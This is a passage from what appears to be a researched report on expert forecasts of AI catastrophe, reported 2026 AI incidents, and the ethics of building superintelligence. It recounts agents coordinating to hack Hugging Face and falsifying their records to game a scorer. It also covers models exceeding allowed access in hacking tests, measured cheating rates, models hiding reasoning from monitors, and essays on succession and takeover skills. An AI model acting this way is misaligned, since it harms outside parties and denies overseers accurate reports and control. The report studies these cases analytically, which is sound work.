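*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) mentions a poll of 67 British and American computer scientists in the early 1970s. About half of those who answered a question on the risk of machines taking over human affairs called it negligible, and most of the others called it substantial.

In 2012 and 2013, Müller and Bostrom asked 170 people how machines able to do most human jobs would affect humanity in the long run. On average, respondents gave a 52 per cent chance to a good or extremely good outcome, 17 per cent to a roughly neutral one, 13 per cent to a bad one and 18 per cent to an existential catastrophe.

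The largest such survey dates from October 2023. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. They asked about machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people, which is closer to superintelligence than most of LEAP's questions. Sixty-eight per cent of respondents thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones. Yet between 38 and 51 per cent, depending on the wording, gave at least a 10 per cent chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction.

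Those two findings are compatible, and many people held both views. Almost half of the optimists gave at least a 5 per cent chance to an extremely bad outcome, while 59 per cent of the pessimists gave at least a 5 per cent chance to an extremely good one. Someone can also think good outcomes are more likely than bad ones without thinking superintelligence would be good on balance. For example, a researcher who expects a 70 per cent chance of modest benefits and a 30 per cent chance of extinction is an optimist by this measure, but would probably oppose building it.

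People who work on AI safety are much more worried. In February 2026, 59 people attending a summit for leaders in existential risk and AI safety estimated the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. The median was 25 per cent and the average 34, and answers ranged from 5 to 95. These figures include outcomes that may not be wholly bad. One respondent put extinction below 10 per cent and thought permanent disempowerment significantly likely, but added that the future might still have value.

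### How far to trust the answers

Surveys differ partly because of who takes part. People who think AI could kill everyone are more likely to make a career of preventing it, and so to attend a summit about it. Müller and Bostrom's survey shows the same pattern. Attendees of conferences on artificial general intelligence had the highest response rate, 65 per cent, and on average gave existential catastrophe a 24 per cent chance. Among the 100 most cited AI researchers, 29 per cent replied, and their average was 8 per cent. Being highly cited doesn't make somebody a good judge of catastrophe either, so it isn't clear which group deserves more trust.

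The wording of a question can change forecasts even more. Grace and colleagues asked some researchers when machines could outperform people at every *task*, and others when machines could do so in every *occupation*. The forecasts gave a 50% chance by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations, even though an occupation is more or less a set of tasks.

The effect is far larger with small probabilities. In another study, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 912 college graduates how likely human extinction was by 2100. When they answered with a percentage, the median was 5 per cent. In a follow-up, people from the same sample first saw examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying from lightning, and then filled in the X in "1 in X". The median dropped to 1 in 15 million, 750,000 times lower. For extinction caused by AI, the median fell from 2 per cent to 1 in 30 million.

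Neither answer deserves much confidence. Asking for a percentage may lead people to give numbers between 1 and 99, and showing them a list of very rare events may lead them to give tiny fractions. Experts have usually thought about the question before, so the wording probably affects them less. LEAP's median expert also gave an estimate as low as 0.08 per cent. But the wording could still partly explain an expert estimate of a few per cent.

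Forecasters have also tended to underestimate how fast AI would advance. In surveys by Grace and colleagues, the predicted date for machines that can do every task moved 13 years earlier between 2022 and 2023. This spring, LEAP's median expert predicted that by the end of 2026 the best AI models would have an 80 per cent success rate on software tasks that take a human expert 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, METR reported that a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model had reached 3.1 hours.

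Forecasts that assume rapid progress can still be sound if forecasters misjudge how fast progress will be, but these conditional forecasts have their own problems. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that AI systems now equal or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions, but lists conditional questions among those on which their skill still needs testing. Most of LEAP's experts were also making forecasts about a scenario they didn't expect. In 2025 the average expert thought that only 23 per cent of the panel would say in 2030 that the rapid scenario came closest to what had happened.

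The biggest problem in applying these forecasts to prevention is that neither scenario matches the choice governments face. Rapid progress by 2030 might stop short of superintelligence, and a slow-progress world where AI is only a capable assistant in 2030 could still build superintelligence in 2060. The slow scenario's 2 per cent risk and life expectancy of 85 both include whatever would happen then. LEAP's two scenarios are therefore more informative about the timing of superintelligence than about never building it.

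The forecasts also don't isolate the effect of AI's abilities. If AI advances rapidly by 2030, it may be because companies and countries were racing and governments failed to restrain them. Some of the extra risk would then come from the race, and a slower, more careful project that reached the same abilities might avoid that part of the risk.

### Why the two camps disagree

Researchers have twice tried to bring forecasters together through discussion, with little success. Discussion should have helped more if forecasters differed because some of them hadn't heard the best arguments. In a 2022 tournament, superforecasters and specialists in various threats to humanity spent four months discussing existential risks, with incentives to share their best arguments. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that the specialists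 were more pessimistic, especially about AI, and that neither group materially changed the other's views.

The Forecasting Research Institute followed this with a smaller and more intensive project in April and May 2023. It recruited 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of whom were superforecasters. The worried participants were experts suggested by the wider effective altruism community and by staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project. For eight weeks the two groups read, debated and looked for questions whose answers could settle their disagreement. The median sceptic worked on the project for 80 hours, and the median worried participant for 31.

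Both groups estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The worried group's median fell from 25 to 20 per cent, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent. Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain why the gap persisted, because each side could summarise the other's arguments well. The organisers had picked people who disagreed strongly, so the size of the gap isn't evidence of how much experts in general disagree.

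If the chance of extinction is 20 per cent, a good outcome must be worth more than 1.25 times the baseline, on the scale used earlier, to justify building superintelligence. If the chance is 0.12 per cent, anything above about 1.001 times the baseline is enough. Two people from these groups could therefore agree completely about the benefits and still disagree about whether to build it.

Yet the two groups agreed on more than is clear from these numbers. Both thought it about 90 per cent likely that AI would exceed human performance in most economically relevant fields by 2100. The worried group gave a 40 per cent chance, and the sceptics 30, of a disaster in the next thousand years, when the question covered a wider range of disasters that included a collapse in population or wellbeing. Much of their disagreement was about timing. The worried group's median date for AI to displace humans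 as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450.

A later date would leave centuries to work on safety and make a ban this decade look premature. But the sceptics still took the risk seriously. One wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk", and another thought that a 1 per cent chance of 60 per cent of humanity dying called for the same policy as a 25 per cent chance.

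Apart from timing, the two groups disagreed about how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to human extinction, how hard it would be even for an advanced AI to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried group compared AI to the arrival of humans, which drove large mammals to extinction on most continents. The worried group also gave more weight to theoretical arguments with many steps, such as MIRI's. The sceptics doubted that such arguments help much in predicting the future.

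Few events before 2030 seemed likely to settle the disagreement. The best question the participants found was whether METR or a similar group would discover that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The organisers calculated that the answer would, on average, narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. The sceptics said that real demonstrations of dangerous abilities would persuade them more than theory had. The worried participants said they would be less worried if years of further progress produced none.

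## What AI systems have done so far

In 2026 AI agents broke into an outside company's computers, which gave the sceptics in that project a real demonstration of dangerous abilities. In the same year, AI settled mathematical problems that people had failed to solve for generations. None of these systems is superintelligent, so it is hard to know how much of their behaviour, good or bad, would carry over to a superintelligence.

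### The incidents of 2026

On 8 July OpenAI set tens of thousands of AI agents to work on a test of hacking skill. Each was supposed to work alone. Flaws in the test made some tasks impossible, and many of the agents given these tasks began looking for ways to cheat. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in five days. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that runs a platform for sharing AI models.

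The agents seem to have been trying mainly to learn how the scoring worked. They could already produce the correct answers, but they expected the scorer to check the records of their work and disqualify them for cheating. Hundreds of agents attacked a real company to get around this check, though as METR understands it, OpenAI had never added one. Some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group, and some falsified parts of their own records. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, the forum version of the report, quotes one agent that refused to join because it judged the plan malicious.

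This is instrumental convergence on a small scale. Each agent only had to pass one test, yet they still found a reason to break into somebody else's computers. That counts against an earlier objection to the idea, which was that a system with a limited goal would have little use for the rest of the world. But METR found that the agents' motive was to get a passing score, which is very different from wanting to disempower humanity.

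The outline of the story is well supported, but the details are less certain. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on "often-unreliable AI agents" to read more than a thousand very long records. OpenAI could remove confidential information from their report. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Ajeya Cotra, one of the three, called the attack a major warning shot and said it might be the last one people get.

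Anthropic's Claude models have also gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during hacking tests. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four cases. The instructions described a simulation with no internet connection, but somebody had connected the test environment to the internet by mistake. Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned but narrow. Each case involved a single copy of the model, which kept to its exercise and did not try to hide what it had done.

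Confusion about what was real explains only part of this. When researchers edited one record to make it clearer that the target was not simulated, Claude Mythos 5 acknowledged a greater chance of real harm but still attacked. The UK's AI Security Institute deliberately allowed internet access in its tests of the same model, which took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

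Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes milder cases. Claude exploited a basic software flaw, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, bypassed a restriction on data and evaded the limits on one of its own tools. Some of the websites involved belonged to American government agencies, and one case was the false report to the Philadelphia police. Anthropic says the cases had minimal impact.

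The website Reward Hacking in the Wild has collected 3,607 public user reports of AI agents misbehaving, under the title *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*. It rates about 79 per cent as negligible or minor and 3.4 per cent as severe. Nobody has verified the reports, and people rarely post about an agent that did its job, so the reports can't show how often agents misbehave.

### How often models cheat

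The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December by the AI safety company Gray Swan, measures how often 20 models cheat in 25 scenarios based on ordinary tasks. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer and overstepping an obvious boundary. In one example, an agent asked to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using and did not report it. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 per cent of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0 per cent. At the other extreme, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8 per cent (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*).

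The seven models that cheated least all came from OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models are among the most capable on sale. This is good evidence that cheating doesn't have to increase with capability and that developers can reduce it.

Rates of cheating depend heavily on the test. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five models in a set of hacking tests cheated and that most would not admit it when asked. The security company Dreadnode told 22 models not to cheat. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) reports that the strictest instructions cut cheating from 33.0 to 8.5 per cent but made four of the models cheat more.

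Low rates of cheating among agents working alone may also be a poor guide to how agents behave together. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat, and 94 per cent of those that saw an accepted cheat copied it. Even after an AI reviewer had rejected a cheat, 34 per cent of agents cheated. The cheating also carried over to new problems. In networks of 256 agents, 44 per cent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the rest.

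This makes even a 0.8 per cent rate of cheating less comforting. If each of 256 agents independently had that chance, the chance that at least one would cheat would be 1 − 0.992²⁵⁶, or about 87 per cent. Whether the others would then follow depends on the model, and Gray Swan's figures do not measure that.

The published figures also describe models less capable than the ones their makers now have. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cites more than two dozen sources who say that both companies have far more powerful models that have been difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. Some of these models reportedly hide their reasoning or invent a cover story for whoever is monitoring them. Some insiders think the problem is fixable, while others want the companies to stop training new models.

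Worried employees are more likely than contented ones to talk to a journalist, so the article doesn't show what most staff think. Stronger models do exist, though. In August, Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) described an Anthropic report on an unreleased model the company used heavily for its own work. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe. That is right, since the Hugging Face agents were running inside OpenAI and one of the models involved was internal.

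### Benefits delivered and benefits promised

The most striking benefits of AI in 2026 are in mathematics. Mills reports that an unreleased OpenAI model helped produce hundreds of proofs, and that a mathematician at Anthropic used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had gone unproven for more than 150 years.

These benefits are already fully realized, because anyone can use a proof once somebody has checked it. They can also lead to further benefits. A guest on Robert Wiblin's podcast was impressed that AI's disproof of a conjecture by Paul Erdős connected two areas of mathematics that nobody had linked before. The same guest expects at least one blatant error per hour when talking to a leading model. Errors do little harm in mathematics, because people or software can check every step of a proof, whereas finding out that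 a drug doesn't work takes much longer.

In a Swedish randomised trial of about 106,000 women, radiologists using AI detected 80.5 per cent of breast cancers at screening, compared with 73.8 per cent for pairs of radiologists without it. Gommers and colleagues published the results in *The Lancet* in January. Using AI caused no more false alarms. Cancers that appeared between screenings were 12 per cent less common with AI, but the difference was not statistically significant. Earlier detection should save some lives, though the trial has not shown how many.

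Insilico Medicine used AI to find rentosertib, an experimental treatment for scarring of the lungs. In September, the company gave it to the first patient in a Phase 3 trial, the large study that usually comes before approval. Even if all goes well, approval is probably years away. A superintelligence might have found the drug in an afternoon, but the drug would still have needed a trial. If a hypothetical drug took four years to discover and eight to test, instant discovery would shorten the wait by only a third. After approval, somebody would still have to pay for the drug, and a health system would have to deliver it.

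The proofs are good evidence that AI can outdo human experts at some kinds of research, but weak evidence about how many deaths superintelligence would prevent. Bostrom's calculation depends on a cure for ageing, and no result from 2026 comes close to one.

The Swedish trial gives some support to the campaigners who think people can get most of the benefits from AI tools. An AI that helps radiologists read X-rays is such a tool, and a ban only on superintelligence would still allow it.

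### Two readings of the same failures

| Evidence from 2026 | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The Hugging Face break-in | Agents with narrow goals may attack outsiders | Whether better training would remove the cause |
| Cheating rates from 0.8% to 62.8% | Developers can make cheating much rarer | Whether it stays rare in teams and in stronger models |
| Proofs of famous conjectures | AI can outdo experts at some research | Whether it can do so where answers are hard to check |
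| Better breast screening | AI tools already improve care | How many lives they save, and how much superintelligence would add |
| The trial of rentosertib | AI can find promising drugs | Whether this one works, and whether more intelligence would speed up trials |

An optimist can read the failures as ordinary engineering problems. Most of the serious ones happened in hacking tests, where the models were supposed to attack something, and several happened because a task was flawed or a test was connected to the internet by mistake. Companies have also started fixing these problems. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a new program that detects a model trying to escape a test, blocks the action and alerts a person. The Anthropic researchers who found leading models resorting to blackmail in invented scenarios say the company has since made substantial progress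 on that problem.

A pessimist can point to the same researchers' newer work, which describes agents altering records, hiding a change to computer code, mislabelling a transcript and coaching a human stand-in. If developers remove one kind of bad behaviour and others appear, they may not have fixed the underlying cause. The program that blocks escapes is useful, but it doesn't change what leads a model to try to escape, and a cleverer model might get past it. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR therefore wants independent investigators to find out whether particular training runs caused the misbehaviour and whether the planned fixes would address those causes.

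It is just as hard to predict future behaviour from good behaviour so far. MIRI argues that a system too weak to seize power may behave well whatever its goals. Training in one area also may not carry over to another. The AI researcher Geoffrey Irving recalls a model at DeepMind that had learned to answer factual questions without being racist. When he and his colleagues trained it to write poetry as well, it wrote very racist poems (*Geoffrey Irving on how to solve alignment*). The developers had not taught it to avoid racism in general, but nobody could tell until it wrote poetry.

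Using the bad behaviour of current systems to predict how future ones will behave is also risky. Some of the July agents misjudged how their work would be scored, and a more intelligent system might not have made that mistake. It might have asked for a better test or cheated so well that nobody noticed, and the incident is consistent with either.

Some evidence is more informative than this. Suppose someone thinks a model is as likely to have dangerous goals as not, and that 95 per cent of safe models pass a certain test. The table shows how the result should change their estimate, using invented pass rates for dangerous models.

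| Share of dangerous models that pass | Chance of dangerous goals after a pass | After a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 10%, because they can't hide their goals | About 10% | About 95% |
| 80%, because they often recognise a test | About 46% | 80% |

A failure is informative in both rows, but a pass provides very little information once models can recognise a test. Neel Nanda, who studies the inner workings of models at Google DeepMind, similarly expects research in his field to be able to demonstrate misalignment, "but failure to do so tells us little" (quoted in Henry, 2026, *Whatever the Odds*).

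### Whether the answers will come in time

Irving was chief scientist at the UK's AI Security Institute and now holds the same post at Resolution, a new research non-profit. In a *Time* essay, *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, Irving (2026) puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50 per cent. He doesn't claim the figure is precise. It reflects several fundamental disputes about AI that he believes people can't expect to settle until it is too late to change course. He wants AI development to pause now.

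Irving thinks an AI would need four skills to kill everyone: hacking, persuasion, concealing its thoughts, and planning and coordinating with other agents. *TIME Essay Warns of 50% Chance Superintelligent AI Kills Humanity* (2026), a summary of the essay, adds that he considers these skills very close to what companies train their models to do. The July agents showed three of the four in some form when they hacked, coordinated and falsified their records, but they were still nowhere near being able to kill everyone.

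Irving expects the answers so late because of what he calls a "phase shift". While models are less capable than people, people can usually judge and correct the models' work. Once models surpass their supervisors, models will increasingly supply the feedback that trains their successors. All the evidence so far comes from before that point. Irving also shares MIRI's worry that a serious enough alignment failure may be irreversible.

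The best reply is that developers don't have to make the jump all at once. They can build a slightly more capable model, test it with the help of earlier ones, and stop if something looks wrong. Irving says the leading companies plan to do something like this by training models to have good character, using them to help supervise their successors, and monitoring the results closely. In about 2018, when both men worked at OpenAI, Amodei was arguing that good behaviour would carry over as models grew. Irving thinks the plan could work, but he doesn't think anyone has a strong argument that it will.

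Companies have at least shown that they can slow down between stages. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that OpenAI delayed its Astra model in August because it could not rule out critical cybersecurity risks. A later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, cheated least of the models in Gray Swan's tests. That is encouraging, although a model that is honest at ordinary tasks can still be dangerous if someone uses it for hacking.

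How much testing in stages reduces the risk depends on how many failures the tests catch. If there were ten stages between today's models and superintelligence, with a 5 per cent chance at each that alignment goes wrong, the chance of getting through all ten without tests would be about 60 per cent (0.95¹⁰). If tests caught four failures in five while there was still time to fix them, it would rise to about 90 per cent. If they caught only one in five, it would be about 66 per cent. The reply therefore depends on tests staying reliable as models become more capable, and reports that some models hide their reasoning are a reason to doubt that they will. Faster progress, such as METR found at Anthropic, also leaves less time at each stage.

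Irving may be too pessimistic about how much people can learn in advance. Resolution itself plans to use mathematics and scaled-down experiments to study problems that arise when a model is more capable than its supervisor. If it succeeds, it could find some of the answers before superintelligence is built.

Even then, people may not agree in time. Cotra (2026), in *Science and speculation*, points out that Svante Arrhenius first estimated global warming from carbon dioxide in 1896, probably about eighty years before anything like a scientific consensus emerged. Scientific norms exclude much suggestive evidence, which makes the eventual consensus trustworthy but slow. This delay is a problem both for governments that wait for a consensus on the danger and for developers who would need a consensus on safety before a ban could end.

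### What should change a fair reader's mind

Another low score on a familiar test should reassure people only slightly. They should be much more reassured if developers traced the July behaviour to its cause in training, removed it, and found that it didn't return in more capable models. It would also help if, in tests designed by outsiders, agents almost never cheated after watching their teammates cheat. It would be better still if one group secretly trained bad goals into models and another group, using weaker models, reliably found those goals.

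A fair reader should worry more if a model that had passed every test turned out to have been hiding its aims, or if agents began attacking outside systems during ordinary work. It would be worse if the agents tried to avoid shutdown or gather resources their tasks didn't require. Another accident in a badly configured hacking test should add much less worry, because people already know such tests can go wrong.

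Among possible benefits, a drug that slowed ageing in people would be far more important evidence than another famous proof, which would add little to what is already known about AI's ability. The drug would show that the long lives in Bostrom's calculation are possible. It would strengthen the case for superintelligence most if only a much more capable system could have found it, but a discovery made with today's tools would strengthen the case for waiting.

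## Whose lives and interests count

Even if a drug could slow ageing and everyone agreed about the risks of superintelligence, people could still disagree about whether to build it, because they differ on whose lives count and how much.

A hypothetical case shows this. Developers can launch a superintelligence today, with a 10 per cent chance that it kills everyone and a 90 per cent chance that everyone alive gets the 1,400 years Bostrom assumes. If they don't launch it, people live another 40 years on average and humanity carries on. A risk that high is plausible. *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, puts the chance of AI causing human extinction within the next decade at more than 10 per cent.

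### People alive today and people who might follow

On a person-affecting view, a choice should be judged by how it affects people who exist or will exist anyway. The launch gives each of them an average of 1,260 years of life (90 per cent of 1,400) instead of 40, so on this view it is far better than never building superintelligence.

Hardly any unborn people will exist "anyway". Bostrom (2003) explains in a footnote to *Astronomical Waste* that any action with a significant effect on the future changes which sperm fertilise which eggs, and so who is born. In practice the view therefore covers people alive today and some already in the womb. Extinction is still terrible on this view. *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction* points out that it would mean 7.6 billion premature deaths, based on the world's population at the time. But in this case the expected loss is smaller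 than the expected gain.

The view implies that if everyone became infertile tomorrow but otherwise lived happily into old age, the only losers would be people who wanted children or cared about what came after them. But most people would consider universal infertility one of the worst things that could happen.

On an impersonal view, possible future people also count, and there could be an enormous number of them. Bostrom estimated in 2003 that our local supercluster of galaxies contains about 10¹³ stars. If each could support 10 billion people, every second of delay in settling them would lose more than 10¹³ potential lives. If people used the stars to power computers that simulate human minds, the loss would be about 10²⁹ lives a second.

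Bostrom concluded from this that reducing the risk of extinction matters more than hurrying, because galaxies last for billions of years. If the future lasts a billion years, a delay of 10 million years loses 1 per cent of it, about as much as one percentage point of extinction risk. If waiting a century would cut the launch's extinction risk from 10 to 9 per cent, the wait would lose a ten-millionth of the future and save an expected hundredth of it, a gain 100,000 times the loss.

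The impersonal view does not support a permanent ban so clearly. Bostrom used the broader definition of an existential catastrophe, which includes a permanent loss of potential as well as extinction. If people could never settle other stars without superintelligence, giving it up forever would be such a catastrophe, and even a launch with a 10 per cent risk would be better. If they could settle them without it, never building it would be better than launching today.

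Bostrom put safety far ahead of speed in 2003, and in 2026 he found that an early launch is often best. The two conclusions are compatible because they depend on different standards of value. In a footnote to the 2026 paper, Bostrom cites the earlier result as the impersonal answer. He had also written in 2003 that someone who cares only about existing people should put more emphasis on speed, since people who die of old age while they wait will miss the benefits.

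The acceptable level of risk also depends on who makes the decision. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* finds that a risk of a few per cent could easily be a rational gamble for humanity, but that selfish people who value their own survival should accept even more risk. Spreading safety techniques may therefore not always reduce the risk, according to the paper, presumably because such people would use the extra safety to launch sooner.

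The impersonal view has an unwelcome consequence of its own. Everyone alive today makes up less than a ten-trillionth of the 10²³ people who could live around those stars at any one time. By Bostrom's arithmetic, a century's delay would be worth it if it cut the risk of extinction by more than a hundred-thousandth of a percentage point, even if everyone alive today died of old age in the meantime. Someone who finds both consequences absurd will want to give some weight to both existing and future people, but neither view helps decide how much.

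### Risk, rights and the wish to go on

Both of these calculations multiply values by probabilities and add up the results. There are several reasons to object to that.

Some people think that the worst outcomes deserve extra weight. Mogensen, in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, covers theories of this kind under the name "risk-weighted expected value". A simple version squares the probability of the better outcome:

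**value = worst outcome + p² × (best outcome − worst outcome)**

Here a 90 per cent chance of success counts as 81 per cent. On the earlier scale, extinction is 0 and a secure future without superintelligence is 1. If success is worth 10, launching is worth 8.1, still much better than never building superintelligence. If success is worth only 1.2, launching is worth 0.97 instead of 1.08, which makes it slightly worse than never building instead of slightly better. Caution about the whole species therefore changes the answer only when the benefits of success are fairly modest.

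Risk aversion doesn't always favour survival either. Suppose humanity's future has an 80 per cent chance of being worth 5 and a 20 per cent chance of containing terrible suffering and being worth −10. On average it is worth 2, but under the formula above it is worth −0.4, which is worse than extinction. Most people would take this as a sign that something is wrong with the formula, or with ranking extinction on such a scale at all.

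Another objection is that nobody has the right to take this gamble on everyone else's behalf. Franzen reports that when the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, he said that it and OpenAI, where he had worked before, were "gambling with our lives". On this view, each person has a claim against being put in serious danger, and a possible benefit doesn't cancel that claim unless the person agrees. A good result would not undo the wrong, just as it would not in the earlier example of operating on an unwilling patient.

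The claim can't be absolute, because every driver puts pedestrians at some risk. People tolerate driving because the risk from each trip is tiny, nearly everyone benefits from cars and lorries, and public rules limit the danger. A company that launched superintelligence with a 10 per cent risk of extinction could perhaps say that everyone would benefit, but not that the risk was tiny.

The best reply is that a ban also violates people's rights. A scientist who retires a year before finding a cure has harmed nobody. But a government that forbids AI companies to develop cures looks more like a man who holds a gun to a surgeon's head until the patient dies, and that man has harmed the patient. The surgeon, however, endangers no one else. Nobody has a right to an operation that has a one-in-ten chance of killing everyone in the city, so at this level of risk the rights argument favours a ban.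 If the risk were one in ten million, the dying would have the stronger complaint.

People also want their children, their culture and humanity to continue, and not only because future lives would be pleasant. In *Why prevent human extinction?*, Fanciullo reports that several theorists think humanity's existence has "final" value, meaning value for its own sake. Mogensen notes that many people agree extinction would be a tragedy, but there is less agreement on why.

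This wish has to be very strong to change the answer in this case. Suppose someone values humanity's survival as much as K extra years of their own life, and humanity would certainly survive without superintelligence. The launch is then worse than never building if

**0.9 × (1,400 + K) < 40 + K**

which means that K must be above 12,200 years, about 300 times what the average person has left. But someone who thinks that 1,400 years would be only twice as good as 40 should refuse if K is above 320, or eight times what they have left. Many parents and patriots might say that humanity's survival matters to them at least that much.

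### Machines as successors

A superintelligence that killed everyone might go on to fill the galaxy with other minds, whereas an asteroid that killed everyone would leave nobody to build anything. The 10 per cent outcome may therefore not be worth 0.

*Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* considers this question from the perspective of total utilitarianism, which holds that the best future is the one with the greatest total wellbeing. On this view, if AIs are conscious, or if having preferences is enough to matter, then it makes little difference in itself whether they share human preferences, as long as they get what they want. The paper also discusses a counterargument that aligned AIs would be more likely to want to create new conscious beings.

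Suppose that a civilisation of such machines would be worth 80 per cent as much as one that people had guided. A 10 per cent chance of human extinction would then reduce the future's expected value by 2 per cent rather than 10. The loss would be the full 10 per cent if the machines felt nothing, and more if they suffered. Even somebody who wants machines to inherit the world therefore has a reason to care about alignment, because there is no particular reason to expect a system with arbitrary goals to create happy minds.

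Some influential people have welcomed succession, the replacement of humanity by AI. Jacobin's *Can Humanity Survive AI?* (2024) reports that Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, called efforts to prevent extinction by AI "speciesist", and that the computer scientist Richard Sutton said that "we should not resist succession". Torres (2026), in *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading*, adds that many other enthusiasts reject replacement by AI but want people to turn into something else, for example by uploading their minds to computers. People could therefore disagree about whether humanity had survived in a given future.

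In *Suicidal Compassion*, Hendrycks (2026) attacks two groups that welcome succession or might risk it. Accelerationists, among whom he includes Page and Sutton, think more intelligent beings are our natural heirs. He calls this a "might makes right" ideology, and he is right that winning a competition doesn't show that the winner deserved to win. He considers utilitarians more dangerous, because they have more influence in AI companies and their concern for wellbeing sounds kind.

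Hendrycks grants that perhaps none of the utilitarians in AI companies would endorse human extinction. He worries about what they would do if they had to choose between guaranteed human survival and the largest possible sum of wellbeing. In his example, the public votes to limit the power of AIs and keep people in charge. Utilitarians who thought this would deprive future AIs of too much happiness might release systems capable of taking over. He calls their influence an "insider threat" and suggests that the government may eventually have good reason to block it.

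There is little evidence that this is likely. Hendrycks cites a single estimate, by the researcher Andrew Critch, that about 10 per cent of AI professionals are comfortable with human extinction because they think AI will be morally superior. He also lists marriages and a shared house that connect Anthropic's staff with founders of effective altruism, but these connections are not evidence of what anyone would do. Many people in that movement are preoccupied with preventing extinction, often because of arguments like Bostrom's in 2003.

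The view Hendrycks attacks has a strong defence, based on the principle that pain is equally bad whoever feels it. People have often found it convenient to deny this about foreigners, slaves and animals, and the principle was right even when most of the public rejected it. If a machine could suffer, being made of silicon would be a poor reason to ignore its suffering. Hendrycks prefers Eigenism, the theory that people should care about others in proportion to how closely they are connected to them. That fits how parents feel about their children, but it could also justify caring more about a pet than about a stranger abroad.

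Impartiality doesn't require replacing people, either. Nobody knows whether machines can feel, and a utilitarian who let humanity die out for the sake of machines that turned out to feel nothing would have sacrificed humanity for no benefit. There may also be room for both people and machines. If people kept one ten-thousandth of Bostrom's 10¹³ stars, they would have a billion stars, and a utilitarian who wanted the rest for happier minds would lose at most 0.01 per cent of the total possible welfare. Hendrycks replies that nobody can control outcomes so precisely, which is a good objection to any plan to hand over power and keep a share.

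His most convincing point is that a small group shouldn't gamble with everyone's future. But that argument is about consent and doesn't depend on whether utilitarianism is true. It applies just as much to a company that launches superintelligence to cure its customers' diseases.

### Futures with vast suffering

Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016) warns that survival, which this report has so far treated as the good outcome, doesn't always lead to utopia. It also warns that the spread of people or misaligned AI through space could cause suffering on a cosmic scale. Researchers call such futures suffering risks, or s-risks.

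Tomasik (2011), in *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering*, estimates a roughly 70 per cent chance that settling space would cause more suffering than it prevents, without counting happiness. He suggests that settlers might spread wild animals to other planets, where most would die painfully soon after birth, as on Earth. Scientists might simulate evolution or warfare in enough detail that the simulated creatures felt pain. Useful programs might contain parts that suffer, and their owners might run them anyway for profit. An unforeseen source of suffering might be worse than any of these.

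Vast suffering could still occur if a superintelligence killed everyone. Tomasik expects that even an AI whose only goal was to make paperclips would experiment on sentient creatures and might run programs that suffer. The launch in the case above could therefore lead to vast suffering whether it succeeded or failed, so someone who prioritizes preventing suffering has a reason to oppose it even if alignment is certain to work.

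If people stayed on Earth, aliens might settle the same region of space. Tomasik supposes that aliens would cause one unit of suffering there and that humane people would cause half a unit. Settling space would then be better than staying if the chance of aliens coming is above 50 per cent. But if there is also an even chance that competition or a rogue AI would displace humane values and cause a full unit, the threshold rises to 75 per cent. He finds it hard to be that confident that aliens would come.

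Tomasik thinks people who share his concerns would do better to offer cooperation in return for safeguards against suffering than to try to stop technology, because somebody would continue developing it anyway.

Brauner and Grosse-Holz, in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, are more hopeful about survival. They first consider what would happen if today's world spread through space unchanged. They judge that human lives are probably good on balance, farmed animals' lives probably bad, and wild animals' lives unclear but potentially bad. In their model, the total is positive if each creature counts in proportion to its number of neurons, and negative if it counts in proportion to the square root of that number. With the square root, an animal with a millionth of a person's neurons counts as a thousandth of a person rather than a millionth, and there are at least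 100 million insects and spiders for every human.

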